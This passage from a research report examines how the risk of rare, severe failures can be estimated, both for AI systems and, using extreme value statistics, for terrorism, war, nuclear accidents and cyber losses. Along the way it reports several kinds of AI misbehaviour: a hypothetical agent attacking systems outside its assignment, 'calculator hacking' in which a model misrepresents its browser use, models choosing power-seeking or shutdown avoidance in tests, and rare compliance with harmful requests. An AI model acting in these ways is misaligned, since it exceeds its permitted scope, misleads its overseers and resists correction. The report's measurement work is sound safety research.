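METR's tasks do seem to differ in this way. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Much of a system's apparently random failure rate therefore comes from particular tasks that it nearly always fails. A dangerous failure of this kind would recur whenever someone gave the system the same sort of task.

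Repeating the tasks can separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run, so the chance that both succeed should equal the success rate on tasks twice as long. In the example, both are 44%. If the chance instead matches the success rate on tasks less than twice as long, the hazard rises within a task, and if it matches the rate on tasks more than twice as long, the hazard falls.

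Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. Pairs of runs from different batches pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older of two data releases, and for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test this way in the newer one. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and the data aren't sufficient to confirm this. These results weaken Hamilton and Ord's case for a falling hazard but don't yet establish that the hazard rises.

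In all of these models, failure means not completing the task, so an agent that completes its task but does serious harm along the way would count as a success.

### How often, how harmful and how much use

In a hypothetical example of such harm, testers give two models the same assignment in a simulation and count how often each one attacks a computer system outside that assignment without being asked. The older model completes an attack in 6% of runs, and the newer, more capable model does so in 30%. Safeguards would have to stop 80% of the newer model's completed attacks just to match the older model's rate.

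As in Anthropic's analysis, a completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to carry it out, and the completion rates combine the two. If the older model tried about as often as the newer one but usually failed, the increase came from skill, and the newer model's completion rate may already be close to the rate at which it tries. If the newer model tried more often, a successor's completion rate could rise well above 30%.

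Testers could tell these cases apart by recording attempts as well as completions. Agents have left their permitted scope in real incidents in 2026, but in a simulation, researchers can control their opportunity to do so.

The improvement that Rabanser and colleagues found on τ-bench doesn't rule out a pattern like this. Agents there handled routine requests, and most violations were errors such as a wrong refund. An attack on an outside system is a drastic action that takes considerable skill. Training that makes a model more careful with refunds may not affect what it does when an attack would help it. An incompetent model can't complete the attack however badly it behaves, so for harms that demand skill, older systems were safe partly because of their limitations.

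A system can fail less often without each failure becoming less harmful. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, with most failures benign and some catastrophic. That is plausible, but there is very little evidence about how the tail changes between model generations. Harm can also change without any change in the model. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish systems that propose work for a person to approve from systems whose output takes effect immediately. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of a system's dangerous errors. Removing the reviewer lets 20 times as many through, so the system would have to make one-twentieth as many dangerous errors to keep harm at the same level. A company could easily decide to remove the reviewer after a smaller improvement than that.

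The third quantity is use, or exposure. Good average performance encourages people to use AI systems more and in more sensitive settings, as in the mountain guide example. The same improvement in capability can make failures rarer, make each failure more harmful and increase use, so it could either increase or decrease severe harm overall.

Developers can also deliberately hold these quantities down by training against a particular failure, blocking dangerous actions, limiting a system's permissions or restricting who has access. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview so tightly that its risk assessment left out the routes to harm that depend on use outside the company. Releasing the model widely later would bring those routes back without changing its capability or alignment.

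## How well have other fields forecast extremes from past records?

Hydrologists, insurers and scholars of war often have to estimate the chance of an event larger than any on record. They can use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how likely even larger ones are, rather than extending a trend in averages. These fields have much longer records of severe harm than AI does, so their experience gives some idea of how well the method works.

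### Extreme value theory

The older approach uses block maxima. A hydrologist divides a river's record into years and keeps only the highest level in each. Mathematicians have proved that if the distribution of such maxima settles down at all as the blocks get longer, it settles into a single family, whatever distribution the daily levels follow. This family is the generalised extreme value distribution:

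chance that a block's maximum is below x = exp(−(1 + ξ(x − μ) / σ)^(−1/ξ))

Here μ is the location, σ is the scale and ξ (xi) is the shape parameter. As *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) explains, the sign of ξ separates three types of tail. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ) / σ)), the Gumbel distribution, which has a light tail. Maxima from a normal distribution approach this distribution. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet distribution, which has a heavy tail, and a negative ξ gives the Weibull distribution, which has a maximum possible value.

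Block maxima waste data, because the second-highest flood of a bad year may exceed the highest flood of most other years. The alternative, peaks over threshold, keeps every event above a high threshold u. For a wide range of distributions, the excess above a high enough threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

chance that the excess is greater than w = (1 + ξw / σ)^(−1/ξ)

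When ξ is 0, this becomes exp(−w / σ). The shape parameter ξ is the same as before, but σ now depends on the threshold. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) describes this as a popular way to model cyber losses.

Analysts have to choose a threshold high enough to exclude ordinary events that don't follow the formula, but low enough to leave sufficient data. Once the threshold is high enough, raising it further shouldn't change ξ, so they try several thresholds and look for a range in which the estimate of ξ is stable.

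The result often takes the form of a return level, the size that events exceed once in N years on average. If λ events a year pass the threshold:

N-year return level = u + (σ / ξ) × ((λN)^ξ − 1)

Suppose losses pass $10 million twice a year and σ is also $10 million. If ξ is close to 0 (a light tail), the 100-year loss is $63 million and the 1,000-year loss is $86 million. If ξ is 1 (a heavy tail), they are $2 billion and $20 billion. Planning for the 100-year loss would therefore cover about three-quarters of the 1,000-year loss with the light tail, but only a tenth of it with the heavy one.

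### Power laws and the sample mean

When ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with a tail exponent α of 1/ξ. In the simplest case, for events above the threshold:

chance that an event exceeds x = (u / x)^α

A power law has a finite mean only if its tail exponent, α, is above 1, and a finite variance only if α is above 2. If α is 1 or lower, the sample mean never settles, because eventually an event is large enough to raise it again. Real harm has some upper limit, so its true mean is finite, but that mean depends heavily on the limit, which may not be possible to estimate from the data. If α is slightly above 1, the mean is finite, but a sample will usually underestimate it.

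In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines that Americans' heights follow a power law but keep their real average of about 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would record many tiny heights in a row and then meet a giant whose height changed the average.

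A small error in the exponent can also cause a large error in forecasts far beyond the data. Suppose an insurer has recorded 50 losses above $1 million in ten years and wants to estimate the chance of a loss above $10 billion, 10,000 times the threshold. If the estimated exponent is 1, its standard error is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events, or 0.14, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.3.

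| Tail exponent | Chance that a loss above $1 million exceeds $10 billion | Average wait | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 630 | 126 years | 7.6% |
| 1.0 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 years | 0.5% |
| 1.3 | 1 in 158,000 | 32,000 years | 0.03% |

The insurer's data are compatible with all three rows, which differ by a factor of about 250. The calculation also assumes that the power law continues to $10 billion. With an exponent of 1, the largest of the 50 recorded losses would typically be around $70 million, so the insurer would have no data to check that assumption.

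### Terrorist attacks

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical fluke. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 and set the threshold for an extreme event at 2,749 deaths, the reported toll in New York. Before fitting any models, they removed the New York attack from the data, which left a 2007 truck bombing in Iraq with about 500 deaths as the largest event.

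For attacks that killed at least 10 people, they found a tail exponent of 1.4. (They report it as 2.4, because they use the exponent of the density curve, which is larger by 1.) To allow for chance variation, they resampled the data at random 10,000 times, refitted the curve each time and averaged the results, a procedure called the bootstrap. A single deadly attack had a 0.000027 chance of being as large as 11 September. Hence:

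expected events = 13,274 × 0.000027 = 0.36

chance of at least one = 1 − exp(−0.36) = 30%

The 90% interval ran from 20% to 41%. When they also re-estimated the threshold in each sample, the chance rose to 35% and the interval widened to between 18% and 67%. Two other heavy-tailed curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, gave lower probabilities, and statistical tests couldn't determine which of the three was right. The researchers then forecast the chance of another such attack in 2012–2021 for three possible numbers of deadly attacks a year:

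| Curve for the tail | 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, 400 attacks a year | 2012–2021, 2,000 a year | 2012–2021, 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The number of attacks affects the forecast even more than the choice of curve. It rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share of attacks that killed at least 10 people stayed at around 8%. A trend forecast would be useful here, because a predicted number of attacks could be combined with the fairly stable tail of deadly attacks.

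Clauset and Woodard also checked the historical estimate using data that ended in 1998 and got similar results, so an analyst at that time could have warned that an attack several times larger than any on record was quite possible. The method couldn't have predicted when or where such an attack would happen.

Its error ranges are less trustworthy. In *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) applied the method to simulated data for which they knew the true probability. In two of six set-ups, the method's 90% intervals contained that probability only 64% and 71% of the time. Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial* that other discussants questioned whether attacks are independent and come from a single distribution. The estimate does depend on how attacks are grouped. When Clauset and Woodard fitted a separate tail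 for each type of weapon, the estimated historical probability rose from 30% to 56%, though with a very wide interval.

A single decade of data can barely test the forecasts. At 2,000 attacks a year, the chance of a decade with no attack on that scale is 54% under the power law and 81% under the log-normal. Such a decade would therefore favour the log-normal by a factor of only 1.5.

### Whether war is declining

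In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined over history. For war, he cites falling death rates relative to world population and the "long peace", the scarcity of large wars since 1945.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, objected that averages are a poor guide to anything as heavy-tailed as conflict casualties. They collected data on 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 casualties, and fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the 331 with at least 25,000. The shape parameter was about 1.5, equivalent to a tail exponent of 0.67, which would make the mean infinite.

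A war can't kill more people than are alive, so they capped casualties at the world population. They call the mean that the fitted tail implies under this cap the shadow mean. For conflicts with over 145,000 casualties, after scaling each to today's population, the shadow mean was 37 million, compared with a plain average of 18 million for the recorded conflicts. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) concludes that methods based on year-to-year changes in the mean underestimate the risk of war.

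The direction of that correction is convincing, but its size depends on the fitted tail holding for conflicts that kill up to everyone alive. No conflict in the data killed more than 19% of the world's population at the time.

In Cirillo and Taleb's data, conflicts with at least 10 million casualties began 133 years apart on average, or 52 years apart after scaling casualties to today's population. If such conflicts occur at random, the chance of going 70 years without one is 59% with the 133-year average and 26% with the 52-year average. *No peace in our time?*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that the population-adjusted figure is right, since more people should mean more deadly events at the same level of violence per person. The long peace is more surprising on that figure, but a 26% chance is still too high to establish a decline.

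In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) tested the long peace more directly. The data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and the largest 51 have a tail exponent of 0.53. Clauset defined a large war as one in the top quarter by battle deaths, with at least 26,625. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and 5 from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

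Clauset then simulated histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changed, keeping the date of each war but drawing its size at random from all 95. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. If the risk is constant, the chance of another war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is about 43% per century.

But the test wasn't sensitive enough to establish that the risk is constant. Clauset calculated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before we could statistically distinguish it from chance. Large wars have been about half as frequent since 1940, but even if the underlying risk halved then, we might not be able to confirm it until around 2100. Clauset accepts that the risk may have changed, but not dramatically.

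Pinker and his critics disagree less about the statistics than the tone of their dispute suggests. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker replied to Taleb that *The Better Angels of Our Nature* spends a dozen pages on the thick-tailed distribution of war sizes and 21 on historians who read too much into trends. Spagat said in a talk on the dispute that much of the book would still hold even if its claim about war were wrong, since it also covers other kinds of violence. There have been too few large wars to settle whether war has declined, so evidence for a decline would have to come from its causes, such as trade or nuclear deterrence.

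The way wars escalate helps explain the heavy tail in their death tolls. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared each year's battle deaths with the previous year's, using data from 1946 to 2008. A tenfold or even hundredfold increase was about as likely as an equally large decrease. Because these changes multiply from year to year, a few wars become enormous. Models without escalation failed to reproduce the largest wars.

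However, very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, while interstate wars had a persistent risk of escalating further. This difference is a reason to be cautious about Cirillo and Taleb's estimate, which pools civil wars, interstate wars and mass killings by dictatorships into a single tail.

### Nuclear accidents

After 1980, nuclear power had fewer accidents per reactor and smaller typical losses, but its worst losses grew. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) compiled 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014 and estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, counting each death as $6 million. The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million fell from the 1970s onwards, dropped sharply after Chernobyl in 1986, and then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 per operating reactor per year.

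The median loss also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail of the distribution became much heavier. The tail was exponential before 1980 and followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.55 afterwards. The Fukushima accident of 2011 alone accounts for nearly 60% of the damage in the database.

An analyst in 1979 who fitted a distribution to the 44 nuclear accidents then known to have cost more than $20 million would have considered a loss on the scale of Fukushima practically impossible. A similar forecast succeeded for terrorism because the tail of the distribution of attack severity stayed roughly the same.

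Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to improvements that suppressed moderate accidents but not extreme ones. They also think the industry began to report more small accidents, which would lower the median without making reactors any safer. The heavier tail is harder to explain by better reporting, because recording more small accidents doesn't add extreme ones like Fukushima. But the evidence for the heavier tail comes from only 59 accidents after 1980 that passed the threshold, three of which stand out from the rest.

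The forecasts are correspondingly uncertain. Wheatley and colleagues estimate a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. That estimate uses the top of their range for the accident rate and an even heavier tail for the largest losses. With the bottom of the range and an exponent of 0.55 for losses of all sizes, the same method gives a 50% chance within about 130 years. The expected yearly loss also depends heavily on the assumed maximum loss. It is about $1.5 billion if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if the worst case costs ten times as much.

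### Cyber losses

Cyberattacks are the closest of these cases to AI misuse, and the losses they cause are also very unequal. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) analyses losses from 2008 to 2020. About 85% were below $2 million, 5% exceeded $10 million, 1.4% exceeded $100 million and 0.17% exceeded $1 billion. The largest 0.5% of losses made up about half of the total.

These percentages allow a rough check on the power law. If one power law covers the whole range, the tail exponent should be the same throughout. Losses become 3.6 times rarer between $10 million and $100 million, which implies an exponent of 0.55, and 8.2 times rarer between $100 million and $1 billion, which implies 0.92.

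The choice of exponent matters when estimating how often losses exceed $100 billion, the damage threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Extrapolating from $1 billion with the first exponent gives one such loss in about 7,500 incidents, while the second gives one in about 40,000. It's unclear which exponent is better, or whether either holds for losses that large.

Published estimates for cyber losses fall between these two values. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) collects exponents from several fields. The table lists them alongside the exponents from the studies above.

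| Events | Source | Tail exponent | How much rarer events become when ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks | Clauset and Woodard | 1.4 | 25 times |
| Armed conflicts | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.67 | 5 times |
| Interstate wars | Clauset | 0.53 | 3 times |
| Nuclear accidents since 1980 | Wheatley and colleagues | 0.55 | 4 times |
| Cyber losses | *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* | 0.6 to 0.7 | 4 to 5 times |
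| Banks' operational losses | *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* | 0.7 to 1.2 | 5 to 16 times |
| Earthquake losses | *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* | 0.6 to 1.5 | 4 to 32 times |

Most of these exponents are near or below 1, where past averages are least reliable. If severe AI harms resemble wars or cyber losses more than terrorist attacks, an average of past AI incidents would be a very poor estimate of the expected harm.

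The result also depends on which events an analyst counts. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) studied 601 technical attacks on cryptocurrency systems, which caused $9.6 billion in losses. Fewer than 50 of them accounted for about 80% of that. The researchers reasonably excluded ten wider collapses, such as the failure of the exchange FTX, because an emergency pause couldn't have prevented them. Those ten collapses caused $61.8 billion in losses, more than six times as much as all 601 attacks combined.

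Elem and Talmon say that the losses in their data follow a power law, but the test they cite suggests otherwise. In the usual version of this test, a small p-value means that the data deviate from the curve more than chance would explain. Their p-value is below 0.001, whereas Clauset and Woodard's was 0.40. The losses are clearly concentrated in a few events, but a power law may not be the right curve for extrapolating to larger ones.

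### Dragon kings

All of these extrapolations assume that the largest events come from the same mechanism as the smaller ones. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, argues that some extremes do not, and calls them dragon kings. The other events follow a power law, but extending it would underestimate the dragon kings. Sornette's proposed examples include epileptic seizures, financial crashes and the rupture of materials.

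*Prediction* (2010) contrasts dragon kings, which are extreme events produced by a different mechanism from smaller ones, with the "black swan" view, in which a great earthquake is a small one that happened not to stop growing. On that view, nothing distinguishes the great earthquake in advance. A dragon king could be more predictable, because its separate mechanism might produce warning signs, such as accelerating growth in a financial bubble.

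It's hard to show that an extreme event is a dragon king rather than part of the same distribution as the other events, because heavy tails produce large gaps anyway. For a pure power law with exponent α, the chance that the largest event is more than r times the size of the second largest is r^(−α). The attack of 11 September killed about 5.5 times as many people as the next-largest attack. The chance of a gap at least that large is 9% with an exponent of 1.4 and 39% with an exponent of 0.55.

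Wheatley and colleagues tested for dragon kings in nuclear accidents. They had 15 accidents above the level of radiation release at which the records seemed complete. On a logarithmic scale, four of these, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, formed a cluster far above the others. A model with a separate group for the cluster fitted significantly better than one without (p = 0.04). But the researchers chose the form of that model after seeing the cluster, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies. When they tested the three largest financial losses instead, the p-values were around 0.1, which is only suggestive.

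Successful warnings would be better evidence. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette reports that his group warned in advance of the 2006 peak in United States house prices and of major falls in the Chinese stock market. To judge the method, we would also need to know how many of its warnings were false and how many crashes it missed.

### What the methods need

Extreme value methods need many comparable events. Estimating a tail exponent to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 400 events above the threshold. The study of interstate wars had 51 events, and the study of nuclear accidents had 59. Clauset and Woodard had about 1,100, and their estimates still ranged from 11% to 35%, partly because several curves fitted the data. More events of ordinary size wouldn't necessarily show which curve is right for the most extreme events.

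Such forecasts also require that the process producing the events stays the same, or at least changes in a way the analyst can model. Some nuclear experts argue that accident statistics can't give reliable risks because the industry changes its reactors after every serious accident. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns even though their customers learn from past losses. That is a fair reason to try, but the change in their own data around 1980 shows how badly the assumption can fail. AI developers replace their systems far more often than the nuclear industry replaces reactors, so an AI record might go out of date before it contained enough severe events to analyse.

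Finally, the extremes have to share a mechanism with the smaller events. The cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 might still be a fair guide if AI mainly lets criminals carry out more of the same kinds of attacks. An analyst could then keep the old estimate of the tail and raise the number of attacks. But if AI agents can compromise one another, the largest attacks could grow in ways the old losses don't reflect.

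## Can tests before release predict failures too rare to appear in them?

AI developers have an advantage over hydrologists and insurers because they can generate their own data by running a model millions of times before release. Common failures will show up in those tests, but the most dangerous failures are probably too rare to appear. Developers therefore have to estimate the frequency of these failures from tests in which they never happened.

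### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer runs n independent trials, chosen at random from the uses the model will face, and sees no failures. If the model fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures is about exp(−n × p), by the same formula as for exposure. This chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. Any failure rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses, the developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total for the same bound.

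The rule also shows what a test of a given size can detect. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses a sample of 100,000 conversations, so a behaviour's true rate must be at least 0.003% for it to have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample.

Even 3 million clean trials are compatible with many failures after release. If people use the model a billion times a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day. To be 95% confident that the expected number of failures is below one, the developer needs three clean trials for every use after release.

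Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explored this limit for targets like aviation's one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would still take 340 years. They also rejected the popular shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. This is valid only if the programs fail independently, which testing can't feasibly confirm at such low rates. A developer who relies on one AI system to catch another's mistakes has the same problem.

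Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much a clean record tells us about the future. Suppose an analyst starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible, and the system then runs for t hours without failing:

chance of no failure in the next s hours = t / (t + s)

Under this formula, a system that has run for a year without failing has a 50% chance of lasting another year. Applied to uses instead of hours, the formula gives a model that has passed a million trials without a failure only a 0.1% chance of getting through a billion uses without one. An analyst who starts with a more favourable view of the system will get a higher probability, but most of the added confidence comes from that starting view rather than from the tests.

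AI developers can run a few million trials more easily than aircraft engineers can, because thousands of copies of a model can hold short conversations at once. But the bound applies only to the kinds of use that the trials represent, and developers must restart the count with each new model.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests resemble real use by starting from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's version of this, called deployment simulation. The researchers take conversations that users had with the previous model, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. An AI grader checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. The share of replies with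 a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

The test used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and compared the method with OpenAI's existing evaluation, a set of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, a type of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses involved extremist content, where no model had given an unsafe reply to the prompts, so they predicted no change.

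Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the result makes sense. Prompts chosen for their difficulty can reveal that a failure is possible without showing how often users will encounter it.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold in its forecasts of exact rates. The worst error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was about 21 times as high, at 35.2.

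For GPT-5.4, the simulation also failed to beat a simple forecast that each misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, where it was closer in 8 of 11 cases. Forecasts are most useful for these behaviours, but nobody knows in advance which ones they will be. Williams and colleagues fixed their final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before they looked at the data used to check them.

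All these behaviours were fairly common compared with the rare failures this report is about. The rarest of the 20 occurred in about one in 45,000 of GPT-5.4's replies. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. That limit may reflect the sample of roughly 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier models, in which a behaviour at that rate would appear once on average.

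The technical paper sets a stricter limit for discovering new kinds of misbehaviour, because it assumes that the audit will notice one only if it appears at least 10 times. With about 700,000 conversations, that means a rate of around one in 35,000. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of it appearing even once would be about 10%.

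### Extrapolating from near failures

A test with no failures can still help predict them, because some inputs come closer to causing a failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to forecast failures among far more queries than they test.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get different replies. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. If a model complies with a request only once in 10,000 tries and otherwise refuses, one test of the query will almost certainly produce a refusal.

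The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score increases with p. The reason for using it is that the highest scores tend to follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of queries above a given score, then for high enough scores:

ln S = a × score + b

This is a straight line with a negative slope a, and it holds when the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, the light-tailed case of extreme value theory. The researchers fit the line to only the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so the line gives:

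score exceeded by one query in n = −(ln n + b) / a

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore adds the same amount to the highest expected score, which is equivalent to multiplying −ln p by the same fraction each time.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, we get the last two rows of this table:

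| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of scale. The probability itself rose a hundredfold between the first two rows, so someone who extended that rise would forecast 1% at 10,000 queries and 100% at 100,000.

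Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, as in the table.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. In the example, about one query in 2.4 billion would produce the behaviour more than half the time.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n replies shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

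Aggregate risk can be high even if every individual query looks safe, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

### Fitting the tail or fitting the average

To test the method, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others was to produce a harmful reply, then compared the forecast with the actual value. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful reply per substance, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of replies to every query.

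Another forecast was based on typical behaviour. It assumed that the test scores followed a normal distribution, with the mean and standard deviation calculated from all of them. This makes −ln p log-normal. Both forecasts used the same test data, so comparing them tests whether typical behaviour can predict extremes.

The forecast from typical behaviour underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail fit, whose underestimates also tended to be smaller. An unbiased forecast would be too low about half the time, so the tail fit tended to overestimate the risk, while the forecast from typical behaviour would more often have falsely reassured a developer.

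The gap was wider for behaviour frequency, where the tail fit was wrong by a factor of six or seven on average, compared with 2,000 to 11,000 for the log-normal fit. The log-normal fit's average error grew as the test went from 100 queries to 1,000, perhaps because the larger tests left only rarer behaviours to forecast.

The tail fit still made large errors, about fiftyfold on average, although it was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk in nearly three-quarters of cases. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. Forecasts from larger tests were better. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

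They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, across 100,000 sets of instructions from imaginary companies. The tail fit again did better overall, though the two methods performed about equally when the researchers averaged over groups of questions. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model's answers may not match what it would do if it could act.

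None of these forecasts went beyond the test by more than a factor of 1,000. The figure of one query in 2.4 billion in the worked example goes beyond it by a factor of more than a million, so we should treat it only as an illustration of the formula. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but they haven't shown that it does.

### When the worst inputs are missing from the test

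The main evidence against the method comes from *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026). They applied the method to real user prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

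They trace the errors to chance, the shape of the tail and missing kinds of input. When the line is fitted the usual way, chance tends to make the forecast too high, so it is unlikely to explain eleven underestimates. The forecast will be too low if the tail is heavier than the straight line implies, or if the deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test missed.

For example, suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, in which case the line will describe only ordinary queries. A deployment of a million queries will contain about 100 that use the trick. If the scores of the ordinary queries contain no information about the trick, no way of fitting the line to them can predict these failures.

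Attackers make such surprises more likely. In the tests by Jones and colleagues, all the queries came from the same source and nobody adjusted them after a refusal. Real attackers try new approaches until one works and can then share it, so a query that would occur by chance once in a billion queries may arrive thousands of times a day. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sets of inputs can be nearly identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes. A developer therefore can't justify the forecast just by showing that the test inputs closely resemble real ones overall.

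Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, using the highest elicitation probabilities seen so far. This would pick up gradual changes in how people use a model, but would help less against an attack that works the first time anyone tries it.

### Measuring rare replies with fewer samples

Forecasting from elicitation probabilities requires measuring them, and it takes a lot of sampling to measure a probability of one in 10,000 directly. Importance sampling reduces the cost. The researcher samples from an altered model that produces harmful replies much more often, then gives each reply a weight to correct for the alteration:

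weight = probability of the reply from the original model / probability of the reply from the altered model

The estimate is the total weight of the harmful replies divided by the number of samples. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the altered model gives it half the time. Each such reply has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If 250 of 500 samples from the altered model contain the reply, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the original model's true rate. Five hundred samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of not containing the reply.

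In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made their altered models by adjusting the internal activity of the original models to make them less likely to refuse. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They also gave several models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the safeguards. When each model gave only its single most likely reply, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests and Phi-4 with 1.0%. After 10,000 random replies to each request, Llama had complied at least once with 74% of them and Phi-4 with 27%. A conventional safety test, which uses only the most likely reply, would therefore have rated the two models almost equally safe and missed the large difference in their rare behaviour.

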